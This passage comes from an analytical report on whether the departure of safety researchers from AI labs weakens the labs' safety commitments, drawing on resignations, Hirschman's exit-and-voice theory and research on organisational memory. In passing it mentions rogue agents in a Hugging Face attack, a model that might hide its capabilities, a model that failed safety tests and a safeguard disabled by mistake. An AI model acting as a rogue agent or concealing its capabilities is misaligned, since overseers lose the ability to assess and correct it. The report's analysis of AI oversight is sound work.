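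Newcomers can also bring skills a lab has never had. French-Owen welcomed the number of senior leaders OpenAI was hiring from outside because he thought the company gained from "new external DNA". Robinson's essay, usually cited as evidence that losing staff is dangerous, also supports this point. 凤凰网 reports that in three and a half years at OpenAI, he never met a colleague with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk. He wanted labs to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do", he wrote (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

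A lab with no turnover and no growth could never hire those people. If Robinson is right, OpenAI's veterans were missing something important from the start, and keeping all of them would not have fixed that. His essay therefore supports changing whom the labs hire rather than protecting the existing culture.

French-Owen described a "very significant" flow of engineers from Meta to OpenAI and thought that OpenAI resembled Meta in its early days, including in its desire to move quickly. These engineers knew how to keep a service running for hundreds of millions of users, which is a useful safety skill, but they wouldn't necessarily know how to plan for an accident that must never happen. The new skills that newcomers bring are therefore reassuring only if the lab chooses people partly for the skills it lacks.

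People who leave a lab can keep working on safety elsewhere. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI, became chief scientist at the British government's AI safety institute before joining Resolution, an AI safety research company, according to HuffPost Greece's *Παραίτηση στελέχους της OpenAI αρμόδιο για την ασφάλεια*. An evaluator who has worked inside a lab has a good idea of which questions the lab would prefer to avoid. Leike and Schulman took their knowledge to Anthropic. Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI years ago, left, worked for the American government's AI safety institute, and has now returned to OpenAI as a voting director.

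For the world as a whole, then, a departure can move safety expertise rather than destroy it. Whether the move helps depends on where an accident is most likely. If ten careful researchers leave a lab that takes risks for one that doesn't, the total amount of safety expertise stays the same, but the lab most likely to cause an accident has less of it. The safer lab might gain little, because it already had many such people. A move into government or outside testing looks better, provided that the labs give the testers access.

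OpenAI responded to Robinson by pointing to its procedures. According to Constantin, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving the live monitoring of its models. The company also repeated its assurance about pausing training or holding models back. None of these measures depends on a particular employee staying, but someone still has to act on what the testers and monitors find, as the failed shutdown showed.

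Some evidence supported the reply. In the same week that Robinson resigned, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of its Astra model because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. HuffPost Greece adds that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing and that OpenAI had suspended training of its most advanced models. OpenAI held back a flagship product even though it had already lost its head of safety and dismissed three safety researchers within three months. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that commitments collapse once key people leave.

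This is still only one decision, and OpenAI made it under unusually close scrutiny. It came soon after the Hugging Face attack, when the company had notified more than 100 organisations of activity by rogue agents. People who have since left may have created the tests, and the effect of their absence would appear later, when the tests need updating for a new kind of model. In an example on the other side, OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team almost as soon as its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, resigned, as Lawfare noted.

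### Pressure as the common cause

The third account is that both sides overstate the importance of turnover. The labs need revenue, and each fears that a competitor will release a better model first. That pressure leads a lab to cut corners on safety, and it also makes safety-minded people unhappy enough to leave. Exits and broken promises would then appear together even if neither caused the other.

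The timing of events at OpenAI gives this account some support. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. According to the article, Altman was apparently trying to bypass safety processes to move faster shortly before the board dismissed him in November 2023. The board had also learned of a breach of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. Sutskever, Leike and Kokotajlo all still worked at OpenAI then, so their later exits can't have caused these problems.

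But their presence did make a difference. Sutskever took his doubts about Altman to three board members, and the dismissal followed. The dismissal didn't last, and perhaps it was a mistake, but outsiders could not have warned the board with the same authority. The episode shows that committed insiders can raise an alarm about corner-cutting, though they don't prevent it.

Comparisons between labs point the same way. Anthropic keeps its staff better than OpenAI does, and according to Tech Brew (2026) it probably spends more time than anyone studying how models could go wrong. Yet Tech Brew also found that it pushes towards more capable models just as aggressively as its rivals. Anthropic has had failures of its own as well, including a configuration error that switched off one of its safeguards by accident. If turnover were the main cause of carelessness, one would expect a clearer difference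 between the two companies. (Nobody has published comparable counts of safety failures at the two, though, so a real difference could easily exist.)

People have also resigned in protest from labs that are good at keeping staff. After Coxon left Anthropic, Joe Benton did too, and Robert O'Callahan, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels left Google DeepMind, according to Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato*. This pattern is better explained by an industry-wide cause than by a fault in OpenAI's management. Hitzig's departure over advertising is an even clearer case of commercial pressure.

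If exits cause the damage, a lab can protect its commitments by persuading safety researchers to stay, with better pay or more computing power for their work. If pressure causes it, a lab that does this will keep its safety team, but the team will still lose most of its arguments. Large share grants could make things worse by keeping unhappy people in their jobs and giving them a financial reason not to complain.

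Both views could be partly true. Commercial pressure might drive out the first few people, leaving fewer staff to object the next time. Exits would then begin as a symptom and become a cause. Campbell's explanation of her resignation fits this pattern, but one person's experience can't show that the pattern is common.

### What evidence could settle

Much of the disagreement comes down to matters of fact that researchers could investigate, although for some of them they would need the labs' help:

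- Do safety staff leave sooner than comparable colleagues at the same lab? If they don't, then hiring is the only way in which a lab's safety staff could lose ground.
- Can the people who now apply a safety rule explain why it exists? An interviewer could put the same questions to them and to the people who drafted it, and compare the answers.
- Do labs usually weaken a commitment before the people responsible for it leave, or afterwards? Weakening that came first would point to pressure as the cause. Weakening that came afterwards would be consistent with damage from exits, though it wouldn't prove it.
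- Among labs that face similar competition, do those with lower turnover keep more of their promises?
- When a lab hires people from aviation or nuclear power, does it start to make different decisions, such as delaying launches that it would otherwise have approved?
- How many of the researchers who leave go on to do safety work elsewhere, and do the labs that they test or advise change anything as a result?

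## What keeps a lab to its promises: committed staff or outside rules

A lab writes most of its own safety commitments and can usually rewrite them, so it needs another reason to keep one that becomes expensive. Some people think mission-driven staff provide that reason, because they are hard to replace and would leave or protest if the lab broke its word. Others, including several former insiders, think even very committed staff can't resist competitive and financial pressure, and that labs need outside rules.

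### Why a lab might fear losing its staff

The case for relying on staff starts with the scarcity of elite researchers. Labs offer them very high pay to stay, as Nolan reported in 2025, and often lose them anyway. Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year, according to Axios. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that scarcity gives employees power. Companies fear that their staff will decide they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep people and hire new ones.

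Coxon's career partly supports this. According to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2026 in part because Anthropic had a reputation for taking safety more seriously. Such a reputation helps a lab recruit, and a lab caught breaking its promises would presumably lose some of it.

Staff also see problems first, because they work with models months before the public does and know which test results made their colleagues nervous. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. If that's right, the people who see the danger best are also the ones whose departure would hurt a lab most.

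A rough calculation shows how far this power goes. Suppose that breaking a promise would gain a lab an amount G, that n people would leave over it, and that each would cost c to replace, counting lost work as well as pay. On money alone, the lab should keep its promise if

n × c > G

If a two-month delay would cost a lab $300 million in revenue and replacing a researcher costs $10 million, more than 30 people would have to be ready to leave before losing them would cost more than the delay. Google's price for getting Shazeer back suggests that one person of his standing might be enough. But if revenue doubles and nothing else changes, more than 60 people would have to be ready to leave, so the same group of committed staff has less power over the company as it gets richer.

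The calculation also suggests that staff who build models have more leverage than staff who check them. A lab that loses its best pretraining researchers falls behind its competitors, whereas one that loses a safety team might launch its next model sooner. Staff pressure is therefore strongest when worry has spread beyond the safety teams, as it has to some extent. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed, guessed that the 1,386 people who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI were 8% to 10% of all frontier lab employees. However, signing a letter is much easier than quitting.

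### Hubinger's reasons for confidence and for fear

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly to Coxon's resignation in September 2026. He agreed that people at the company really believe AI could kill everyone. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). (The news site KSL mistakenly reported his estimate as under 10%.) He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

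In a follow-up post, which Financial Express reproduced, Hubinger said he thought the risk from present models was low. He worried about a superintelligence that could arise once AI systems improve their own successors, which he said was happening faster than the company had expected.

Hubinger has an obvious interest in thinking well of his employer. But shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, he wrote publicly that the company had no plan for the most important problem it faced. An employee who only wanted to protect his shares would be unlikely to write that, so his good opinion of his colleagues deserves some weight. That opinion is about their intentions, though, and Anthropic could still fail despite trying its best.

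### Coxon's case that good intentions lose to the race

Coxon, a 27-year-old who had joined OpenAI in 2023, agreed with Hubinger about the danger but drew the opposite conclusion about what to do. He wrote that many OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic, he said, understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company had no right to take, CTech reported.

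Coxon gave a fuller account in a New York Magazine feature of 5 October 2026, whose English title thezvi gives as *What Would You Do If Your Employer Could Destroy the World?* The magazine interviewed eight people who had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a detailed Chinese summary (不懂经, 2026), reports that Coxon's work at first felt much like any other mathematical research, and that he was content to leave strategy to others. Then he saw what the company expected its next models to be able to do. He made up his mind after a conversation with Anthropic's head of research about plans for the coming year. Some of the people involved no longer expected government regulation to arrive in time, and had even less hope for international cooperation.

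Coxon said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He was predicting that a company under pressure to race will eventually cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He had been there only four months, so he was not in a good position to say how the company behaves when a promise is hard to keep. He also still owned shares in OpenAI, so he hadn't given up every financial interest in the industry, although attacking both companies seemed unlikely to protect that interest.

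Some AI enthusiasts saw Coxon's resignation as part of a coordinated plot to bring in regulations that would favor the biggest companies. Coxon says in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* that he decided to leave on his own, then asked friends and people in the AI safety community for advice. Groups that had long warned about AI amplified what he said, which helps explain how a little-known researcher got so much attention but has no bearing on whether he was right about the race.

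Jeff Wu, who spent six years at OpenAI and worked on its superalignment team, told New York Magazine something similar. He moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left there too. In his account, OpenAI emphasised the benefits of AI and so had to play down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic emphasised the risks and so needed to cast its competitors as villains. He said both companies used their story to arrive at the same decision, which was to build a more powerful model.

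Kokotajlo described the same reasoning as a kind of moral debt. A lab gains power and credibility by advancing a technology it considers dangerous, and it intends to use them later for good purposes such as better regulation. As long as it has competitors, it can always put off doing so.

A serious problem with treating mission-driven staff as the best safeguard is that their sense of mission may persuade them to accept a broken promise. Coxon recalled that Anthropic's staff argued at length in writing, called themselves "ants", and willingly took duller, lower-status jobs when the company needed it. If one of them believes the world is safer with Anthropic ahead, she has a moral reason to agree to shorten a safety test so that a less careful rival doesn't get there first. A colleague who came for the salary wouldn't have that reason, though he might not object either.

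Marks, who stayed, gave much the same explanation as the eight interviewees, who had all left and so would be expected to be more disillusioned. He wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Nolan adds that Anthropic was then preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. A sum like that makes G very large in the calculation above.

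### The case for outside oversight

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were two of the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023. In a May 2024 essay for The Economist, they wrote that they had joined the board cautiously hopeful about OpenAI's unusual structure, in which a non-profit board with a duty to humanity controlled the company. Their experience convinced them that self-governance cannot reliably withstand profit incentives, and they called on governments to regulate.

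The board members had far more formal power than any researcher, yet the staff's threat to resign together helped to reverse the board's decision within days. The staff used their leverage against the people whose job was to oversee the company. Such leverage protects a safety commitment only if the staff care more about the commitment than about whatever else is at stake.

Toner and McCauley had lost the fight, so they had a reason to blame the system rather than how they handled the dispute. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied in The Economist that a law firm's review had found no safety concern that made the dismissal necessary. Even if that is right, the episode shows how weak the board's legal authority was once staff and investors opposed it.

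After leaving OpenAI, Miles Brundage founded AVERI, an independent body that aims to audit labs' processes, evaluations and safeguards so that the public can check how they make decisions. He told New York Magazine that his reason was, roughly, that nobody should let companies mark their own homework.

Brundage helped to spread the term "iterative deployment" at OpenAI, and thezvi quotes him as regretting it. He still thinks that a lab should learn from experience what it can't learn otherwise, but he complains that the phrase became an excuse for sloppiness, because companies could use it to justify shipping a product with flaws they already knew about. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon told him not to regret it, arguing that iterative deployment is how the industry would find out that further scaling is too dangerous. Whoever is right, a well-meaning insider coined or popularised a principle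 and had no control over what it came to mean. An auditor with a written standard could at least ask whether a company knew about a flaw before launch.

The strongest reason for outside rules is that they can bind competitors. Hubinger and his colleagues might persuade Anthropic to wait, but they can't make OpenAI wait, and if they fear OpenAI more than they fear their own employer, they may not try. Two people told The New York Times, in an article republished by The Irish Times, that the labs also worry that agreeing among themselves to slow down would break antitrust law. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* points to nuclear treaties, which set rules for every party and included ways to verify that the others were complying.

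One weakness of outside rules is that labs help to write them. Wiblin criticises a draft federal bill that Anthropic had quietly circulated, under which only the Commerce Secretary could ask a court to halt the training of a dangerous model. After an outcry, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrode state laws. Wiblin still thought the changes too small and asked the company's staff to keep up the pressure. So at least some supporters of regulation think its quality depends partly on lab staff.

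### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave ("exit") or complain and try to change it ("voice"). Economists had mostly studied exit, assuming that a firm that loses customers will notice and improve. Hirschman had been puzzled by the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad even though trucks competed with them for freight.

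He argued that the trucks made things worse. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained the loudest, were the first to switch. Because the government covered the railway's losses, the missing revenue barely affected it. An organisation that is easy to leave can therefore lose the people who would have fixed it.

AI labs resemble the railway in both respects. A senior researcher can find a job at a rival within days, and a lab with plenty of investors' money can hire a replacement. OpenAI's group working on AGI safety shrank by nearly half in 2024, by Kokotajlo's count. The people who left had been OpenAI's most persistent internal critics, so the company had fewer such critics to answer to afterwards.

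Hirschman argued that voice works better when the person complaining could credibly leave, because managers can safely ignore someone who has nowhere else to go. Loyalty also helps, by which he meant an attachment that makes people delay leaving and try voice first, without ruling exit out. A loyal employee who says "I will resign if you do this" is more useful to an organisation than one who has already resigned or one who never would.

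Unvested shares weaken a lab employee's threat to quit. A researcher who would lose several million dollars by leaving in March can't threaten to leave very convincingly, and her manager knows her vesting dates. Once the shares vest, her threat becomes more believable, and she may also be rich enough not to need the job.

### Should a worried researcher stay?

Hirschman also saw that leaving doesn't always get a person away from a problem. Unlike someone who switches to a better brand of car, someone who leaves a lab because it might cause a catastrophe is in as much danger as before. In such cases, he argued, it can be rational to stay to prevent something worse, and a person who does leave has reason to do so in protest and keep fighting from outside.

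The best argument for staying is that the most important decisions are still to come and only employees will have any say in them. An alignment researcher who stays might notice signs that a new model is hiding what it can do, while a replacement might miss them. Pamela Mishkin, who led economic research at OpenAI before leaving, has encouraged worried employees to consider how to use their "leverage in staying", the Irish Times reported. She was announcing a coalition to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments.

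Christiano made a similar choice at a higher level. *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that he joined OpenAI's non-profit board in September 2026 while saying that neither OpenAI nor the industry in general was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Unlike most researchers, who can only argue for their views, a director can also vote.

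Staff who argue their case inside a lab may not get far. Kokotajlo told New York Magazine that OpenAI's leaders were very good at listening to everyone, saying they agreed, and then doing nothing. The Decoder reported that when staff raised concerns about the company's Pentagon contracts, Altman told them, "You don't get to weigh in on that." Speaking up can also be risky. Tomek Korbak posted that he was very happy to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of what OpenAI did. The company later dismissed him, though it denies firing anyone for raising safety concerns.

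The best argument for leaving is that a researcher's work and reputation help the lab do what she objects to. The Algorithmic Bridge argues that AI companies will try to keep worried employees because appearing to care is good for business. Hirschman noticed something similar among American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War. Their superiors came to expect their objections and could discount them in advance, while the officials felt they had done their duty by objecting. He also described a trap in which the worse things get, the more a person feels she must stay. Coxon told New York Magazine that staying at a lab can be a way of coping with powerlessness, since it is comforting to at least watch the next model being trained.

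Leaving can also encourage other people to speak up. After Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues that "Jacob took the group chat public", and within days researchers at several labs were urging their executives to pause. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day. He used his exit to get attention for his views, so exit and voice were not really alternatives in this case. Later leavers can't count on the same effect. When Robinson resigned a few weeks afterwards, he admitted that such announcements had become something of a cliché.

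Alex Turner tried voice before exit, which is probably the order Hirschman would have recommended. Before resigning from Google DeepMind over its Pentagon deal in July 2026, he rallied more than 250 employees behind a petition and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative proposal, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*. He left once he had good evidence that voice had failed. Google says it still opposes using AI for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner objects that nothing binds the company to that position.

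Whether a worried employee should leave depends largely on their job. Coxon made models more capable, so by leaving he stopped contributing to the race he was complaining about. If Hubinger left, Anthropic would lose some of its ability to find out whether its models are safe, and the race would continue at about the same speed. One can consistently think that Coxon was right to leave and that Hubinger is right to stay. For someone in Hubinger's position, the sensible precaution against Hirschman's trap is to write down now which broken promises would make them resign, and to show the list to a friend who doesn't work there.

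### What each view predicts when a promise becomes costly

Suppose a lab has promised not to release a model until certain safeguards pass their tests. The safeguards fail, a competitor launches a similar model that week, and every month of delay will cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

If committed staff keep a lab to its promises, one would expect the people who ran the tests to object before the decision, and the lab to usually wait even when no law requires it to. Labs with more mission-driven staff in hard-to-fill jobs would wait more often than others. If a lab went ahead anyway, people close to the decision would probably resign, and the lab would then have trouble recruiting.

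If competition and money decide whether a lab keeps a promise, the lab will probably reword the promise or decide that its tests were too strict before it breaks the promise openly. Many of its staff will go along because they think the competitor is worse. Labs with very different cultures would probably weaken similar promises at about the same time, whenever the race gets closer. Long delays would probably happen mainly when a rule holds back every competitor or when an accident has made launching more expensive than waiting.

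OpenAI's decision to shelve a new version of Astra fits either explanation, since both its own researchers and people outside the company were pressing it to be careful. A costly delay while nobody outside the lab was watching would be a better test, but outsiders would probably hear of it only from someone who worked there.

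## What organisations forget when experienced people leave

The harm turnover does depends largely on how much of the leavers' knowledge survives in documents, tools and the remaining staff. Nobody has published measurements of this from inside an AI lab. Researchers have measured it elsewhere, mostly in places where they could count hours of work or faulty products, and their results are mixed.

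### Where the knowledge sits

James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson gave the standard account in a 1991 paper on organisational memory. They thought an organisation stores information about its past in five "retention bins": the memories of individuals, the culture, the procedures that turn inputs into outputs, the structure of roles, and the physical workplace. Former employees and other outsiders also hold some of this information.

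At an AI lab, a researcher who remembers why a test once gave a false alarm is an example of memory held by individuals. A habit of treating every surprising result as a bug until someone proves otherwise is part of the culture, and a launch checklist is a procedure. A post such as head of preparedness is part of the structure, because staff can see from a vacancy that someone is supposed to do the job. The seating plan also matters a little if the people who test models overhear the people who train them.

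A resignation immediately empties only the first bin, so there is good reason to expect a lab to cope with any single departure. But the other bins depend on people who can interpret them. If nobody remembers why an item is on the launch checklist, staff may skip it when rushed, or keep following it after it has stopped making sense.

Groups also need to know who knows what. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this transactive memory, and first described it in couples. One partner remembers the birthdays and the other remembers when the car needs a service, so neither has to remember both. In the 1990s, Richard Moreland, Linda Argote and colleagues tested the idea by teaching small groups of students to assemble a radio. Groups that had trained together later made fewer mistakes than groups whose members had trained separately. The advantage disappeared when people who had trained together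 were reshuffled into new groups, although everyone had received the same training.

This kind of memory depends on connections between people, so when people leave, a team loses a larger share of it than of its members. A team of ten has 45 pairs of colleagues. If three people leave, the team loses 30% of its members but 24 of its 45 pairs (53%). Hiring doesn't restore them quickly. By the earlier estimate, about 58% of OpenAI's staff have been there for less than a year, so the chance that two randomly chosen employees have both been there for at least a year is about 18% (0.42 squared). The real figure within an established team is surely higher, since people don't choose their collaborators at random.

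A reorganisation can do the same damage without anyone leaving, and exit rates would not show it. When OpenAI spread its preparedness work over several teams in 2025, people would have had to work out again whom to ask about what, even if every document had survived and every researcher had stayed.

### Know-how that faded on an assembly line

The best-measured case of an organisation losing know-how comes from aircraft manufacturing. *Learning and Forgetting*, an economics paper by Benkard, studied the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984, using company records of the labour hours for each plane.

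At first the plant followed a standard learning curve, in which each doubling of the number of planes built cuts the labour per plane by a fixed percentage. For the first 112 planes, that percentage was about 30. Plane 112 took 226,000 hours of labour, about a sixth of what the first one had taken. After that, the hours per plane rose again and stayed high for years.

Benkard considered several ordinary explanations. There was a strike in late 1977, but output was already very low by then, and hours peaked again in 1980. If Lockheed had been keeping idle workers on the payroll, hours per plane should have peaked when output was lowest, and they peaked when it was high. What did fit was a small change to the learning curve, in which experience fades. If E is the plant's experience in a given month and q is the number of planes it builds, then

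E(this month) = δ × E(last month) + q(last month)

If δ is 1, no experience fades, and the plant's experience equals the number of planes built so far. Benkard's best estimate was 0.96 per month, which leaves 61% of the plant's starting experience after twelve months. Letting experience fade reduced the model's squared errors from 12.9 to 2.9.

In Benkard's preferred versions of the model, doubling a plant's experience reduces labour by 35% to 40%. This implies that a plant that built nothing for a year would need roughly 36% to 43% more labour for its next plane.

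Benkard had no staff records and inferred the role of turnover, so it is less clear how much of this loss came from people leaving. Lockheed's output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year, so it laid people off and often couldn't get the same workers back. Its union contract also gave senior workers the right to move into better jobs and to displace junior colleagues during layoffs. A single vacancy could move up to ten people, each of whom had to learn a new task. Since some assemblies took up to four weeks, a worker might repeat a task so rarely that he forgot it. A loss of 39% a year is far more than ordinary resignations would explain, so the reshuffling and the slow pace probably caused much of it.

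### Departures and defects

Software development is closer to what AI labs do. Audris Mockus (2010) studied a large software project and found that customers were more likely to report defects in code if people had recently left the organisation. An influx of newcomers had no such effect. Aranda (2011) suggested in the review *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* that newcomers might be harmless because they start with simple tasks. Mockus thought the technical complexity of the code mattered more than anything about the staff, but his measures of organisational change still explained over 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was.

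Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015) repeated the analysis on Google's Chrome browser in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects* and got the opposite result. Departures and arrivals both went with fewer defects. They pointed out that Chrome was growing quickly, whereas Mockus's project, telephone-switching software at the company Avaya, had been going through layoffs and experiments with outsourcing. That difference plausibly matters, because people leave a shrinking company in a hurry or in a bad temper, and their work falls to colleagues who are already overloaded. A growing company can put two people on the work of the one who left. Chrome's managers may also have moved people around most in the parts of the code that were already in good shape, which neither study could rule out.

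A Microsoft study of Windows Vista doesn't establish that departures cause software failures, though researchers often cite it as evidence that they do. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili tried to predict which of Vista's 3,404 components, totalling more than 50 million lines of code, would fail in the six months after release. They used eight measures of the people behind each component, including how many of its engineers had since left the company. Using all eight together, they identified 84% of the failure-prone components, and 86% of the components they flagged were failure-prone. When they used how much the code had changed instead, the corresponding figures were 80% and 79%.

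Nagappan and colleagues reported that dropping any of the eight measures made the predictions worse, but not how much the measure of departed engineers contributed on its own. The other seven include how many people had edited the component and how many departments they came from. So the study is strong evidence that a team's organisation affects its software, but weak evidence about the effect of people leaving.

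As a baseline, it also reports that only a third of Vista's engineers had written code for the released versions of Windows XP or Windows Server 2003. A typical older component had 31 engineers, and just 2 of them had worked on it for Server 2003. Evidently a company can build an enormous product mostly with people who are new to their part of it. But 61% of the engineers had a manager who had contributed code to those earlier versions, so someone who remembered the earlier work was often one level above them. A lab that grew tenfold in three years will find it harder to provide such managers.

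Robillard interviewed 27 developers and managers at three companies about what they miss when a colleague leaves, and concluded in *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice* that the usual remedies work only if a team adapts them to its own circumstances. A handover document that suits a team maintaining old code may be useless to one that rewrites everything each quarter.

### What payday does to a phone factory

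In all the software studies, bad management might have caused both the departures and the bad code. Moon, Loyalka and colleagues (2022) largely avoid this problem in *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover*, a study of a Chinese factory. They traced each of nearly 50 million mobile devices to its assembly line and week of production, then counted how many needed repair or replacement over the next four years.

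The factory paid its workers monthly, and many who wanted to quit waited until payday, so turnover jumped the week after for a reason unrelated to how well the line was running. Devices made in those weeks failed 10.2% more often than devices made in the weeks just before payday, when the fewest people quit. After allowing for workload, component quality and the factory's growing experience, each extra percentage point of weekly turnover raised failures by 0.74% to 0.79%. The cost came to hundreds of millions of dollars.

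Payday might also affect the people who stay, for instance if they are tired or distracted that week, and then some of the harm attributed to turnover would have another cause. But this is still the most convincing evidence that losing workers makes a product worse.

All these devices had passed strict tests before leaving the factory. In the 2020 working paper, Moon and colleagues gave the example of a slightly misplaced battery, which works perfectly on the test bench but later supplies power unevenly until the screen degrades. AI labs rely on tests too, and a model could pass them all even though someone new to the job had set up one of the tests slightly wrong.

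The factory lost an average of 5.1% of its line workers a week, while an exit rate of 18% a year, roughly OpenAI's, is less than 0.4% a week. Applied directly to that rate, the factory's results would mean about 0.3% more failures than with no turnover, which nobody would notice. But an assembly worker does a standard task that a replacement can learn in days, whereas a lab might lose the only person who understands a system. The study supports the claim that turnover can cause failures that quality control misses, but it doesn't show how much damage to expect at a lab.

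### The average effect is tiny

Across pooled studies, higher turnover goes with only slightly worse performance. In *Collective turnover*, Hancock, Allen and Soelberg (2016) combined 159 studies of teams and whole organisations and found a correlation of −0.04 between turnover and overall performance. A correlation of 0 would mean the two are unrelated, and −1 would mean that performance always falls in exact proportion as turnover rises. Squaring −0.04 gives the share of the differences in performance that turnover accounts for, about 0.2%. *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance*, an earlier review with 48 samples, found a correlation of −0.03.

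Turnover can matter more in some settings than the average suggests, because the average combines restaurants, banks and hospitals and treats the departure of a bad employee the same as that of a good one. The correlation is much stronger for some outcomes, at −0.22 for quality of service and −0.23 for innovation, which is probably the closest thing in the data to a research lab's work. Even these correlations each account for only about 5% of the differences between organisations.

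Hancock and colleagues also looked for the best level of turnover. With data from 35 studies, they found a very slight curve in the relationship between turnover and performance (0.004), which they took as a hint that performance rises with a little turnover and then falls. In ordinary regression, a positive number would instead suggest that each further departure does slightly less harm than the one before. Either way, the curve is too slight for a lab to use in setting a target for turnover.

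Their result on contagion is more useful. Units with more transfers, dismissals and other personnel changes also had higher turnover, with a correlation of 0.35 overall and 0.44 for people who left by choice. Campbell's complaint about how OpenAI changed after key colleagues left fits this well. But a bad manager could produce the same pattern by driving out several people who had no influence on each other's decisions.

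### Nuclear weapons and the space shuttle

Averages are also a poor guide to work where the worst failure is rare but enormous. Two well-known cases are closer to what people fear at AI labs.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapons designers for a 1995 paper. The physics was in textbooks, and the weapons laboratories had some of the best computers in the world. But the designers said that the computer models were only approximations, and that knowing when to trust one took years of designing devices and seeing how they performed in tests. The United States had stopped nuclear testing in 1992. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if nobody designed or tested new weapons, this judgment would disappear as the designers retired, and the world could to some extent "uninvent" the bomb.

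The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies, and Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but both took longer to build a bomb than the Manhattan Project had. Some of that time went into producing plutonium, so missing know-how can't explain all of it. Both eventually succeeded, as other countries did later, so capable people seem able to recover lost tacit knowledge if they have enough time, which a lab with a launch next week does not.

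An evaluator at an AI lab has a job similar to that of those designers. She uses a test to estimate something she can't observe directly, such as whether a model would really help someone build a weapon, and she has to judge when the test is misleading. If labs replace their tests every few months, she may never get the years of comparison that the weapons designers had, even if she stays.

The second case is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in February 2003, 17 years after Challenger. A piece of insulating foam had broken off during launch and damaged the wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The investigating board found what it called echoes of Challenger. By 1986, managers had grown used to damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets because the shuttle kept coming back safely, and by 2003 they had grown used to foam breaking off. In both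 cases, worried engineers had to prove that the flight was unsafe.

The board compared NASA with the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, where the director serves for at least eight years and staff record the reason for every technical requirement. The Navy had also taught the lessons of NASA's Challenger accident to more than 5,000 of its people. NASA had no equivalent programme.

Departures alone don't explain either disaster. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, compare several accidents and argue that the hazards were usually well known beforehand, but organisational, political and economic pressures kept anyone from acting on them. Before Challenger, some engineers at NASA and its contractors knew about the problem with the seals. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called what happened there the "normalization of deviance", meaning that people gradually come to accept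 a warning sign as normal.

Experience can make this worse. A manager who has watched dozens of shuttles return with foam damage has a good deal of evidence that foam is harmless, and a newcomer who finds it alarming looks naive. Something similar could happen to a lab's veterans after enough launches without serious harm. OpenAI has said that its early caution over GPT-2 was a mistake. That might be a sensible correction or the beginning of this process, and the two would feel much the same to people inside the company.

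Kroll and colleagues suggest that AI developers should give safety staff senior positions and protect "curmudgeons", their term for relentlessly critical people. They think talk of existential risk from future AI distracts from harms in present systems, so this advice doesn't come only from people who worry about that risk. If they are right, who leaves matters much more than how many, because a lab could lose a tenth of its staff and be no worse off, but losing even four curmudgeons could leave nobody to point out its safety problems.

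### How turnover can help an organisation learn

The best theoretical argument for some turnover comes from a simple model that the organisation theorist James March published in 1991. In the model, reality is a list of statements, each true or false. Every employee has beliefs about some of them, and the organisation has an official view, which March called its code. In each period, employees adopt some of the official view, and the official view shifts towards the beliefs of employees who are right more often than it is.

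In March's model, if there is no turnover, everyone eventually agrees with the official view. Learning then stops, and any mistakes left in that view become permanent. March added turnover by replacing some employees at random with newcomers who had no special knowledge. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they disagreed with the official view and were sometimes right. Where employees absorbed the official view quickly, moderate turnover therefore left the organisation knowing more. Too much turnover was harmful because people left before the organisation could learn from them.

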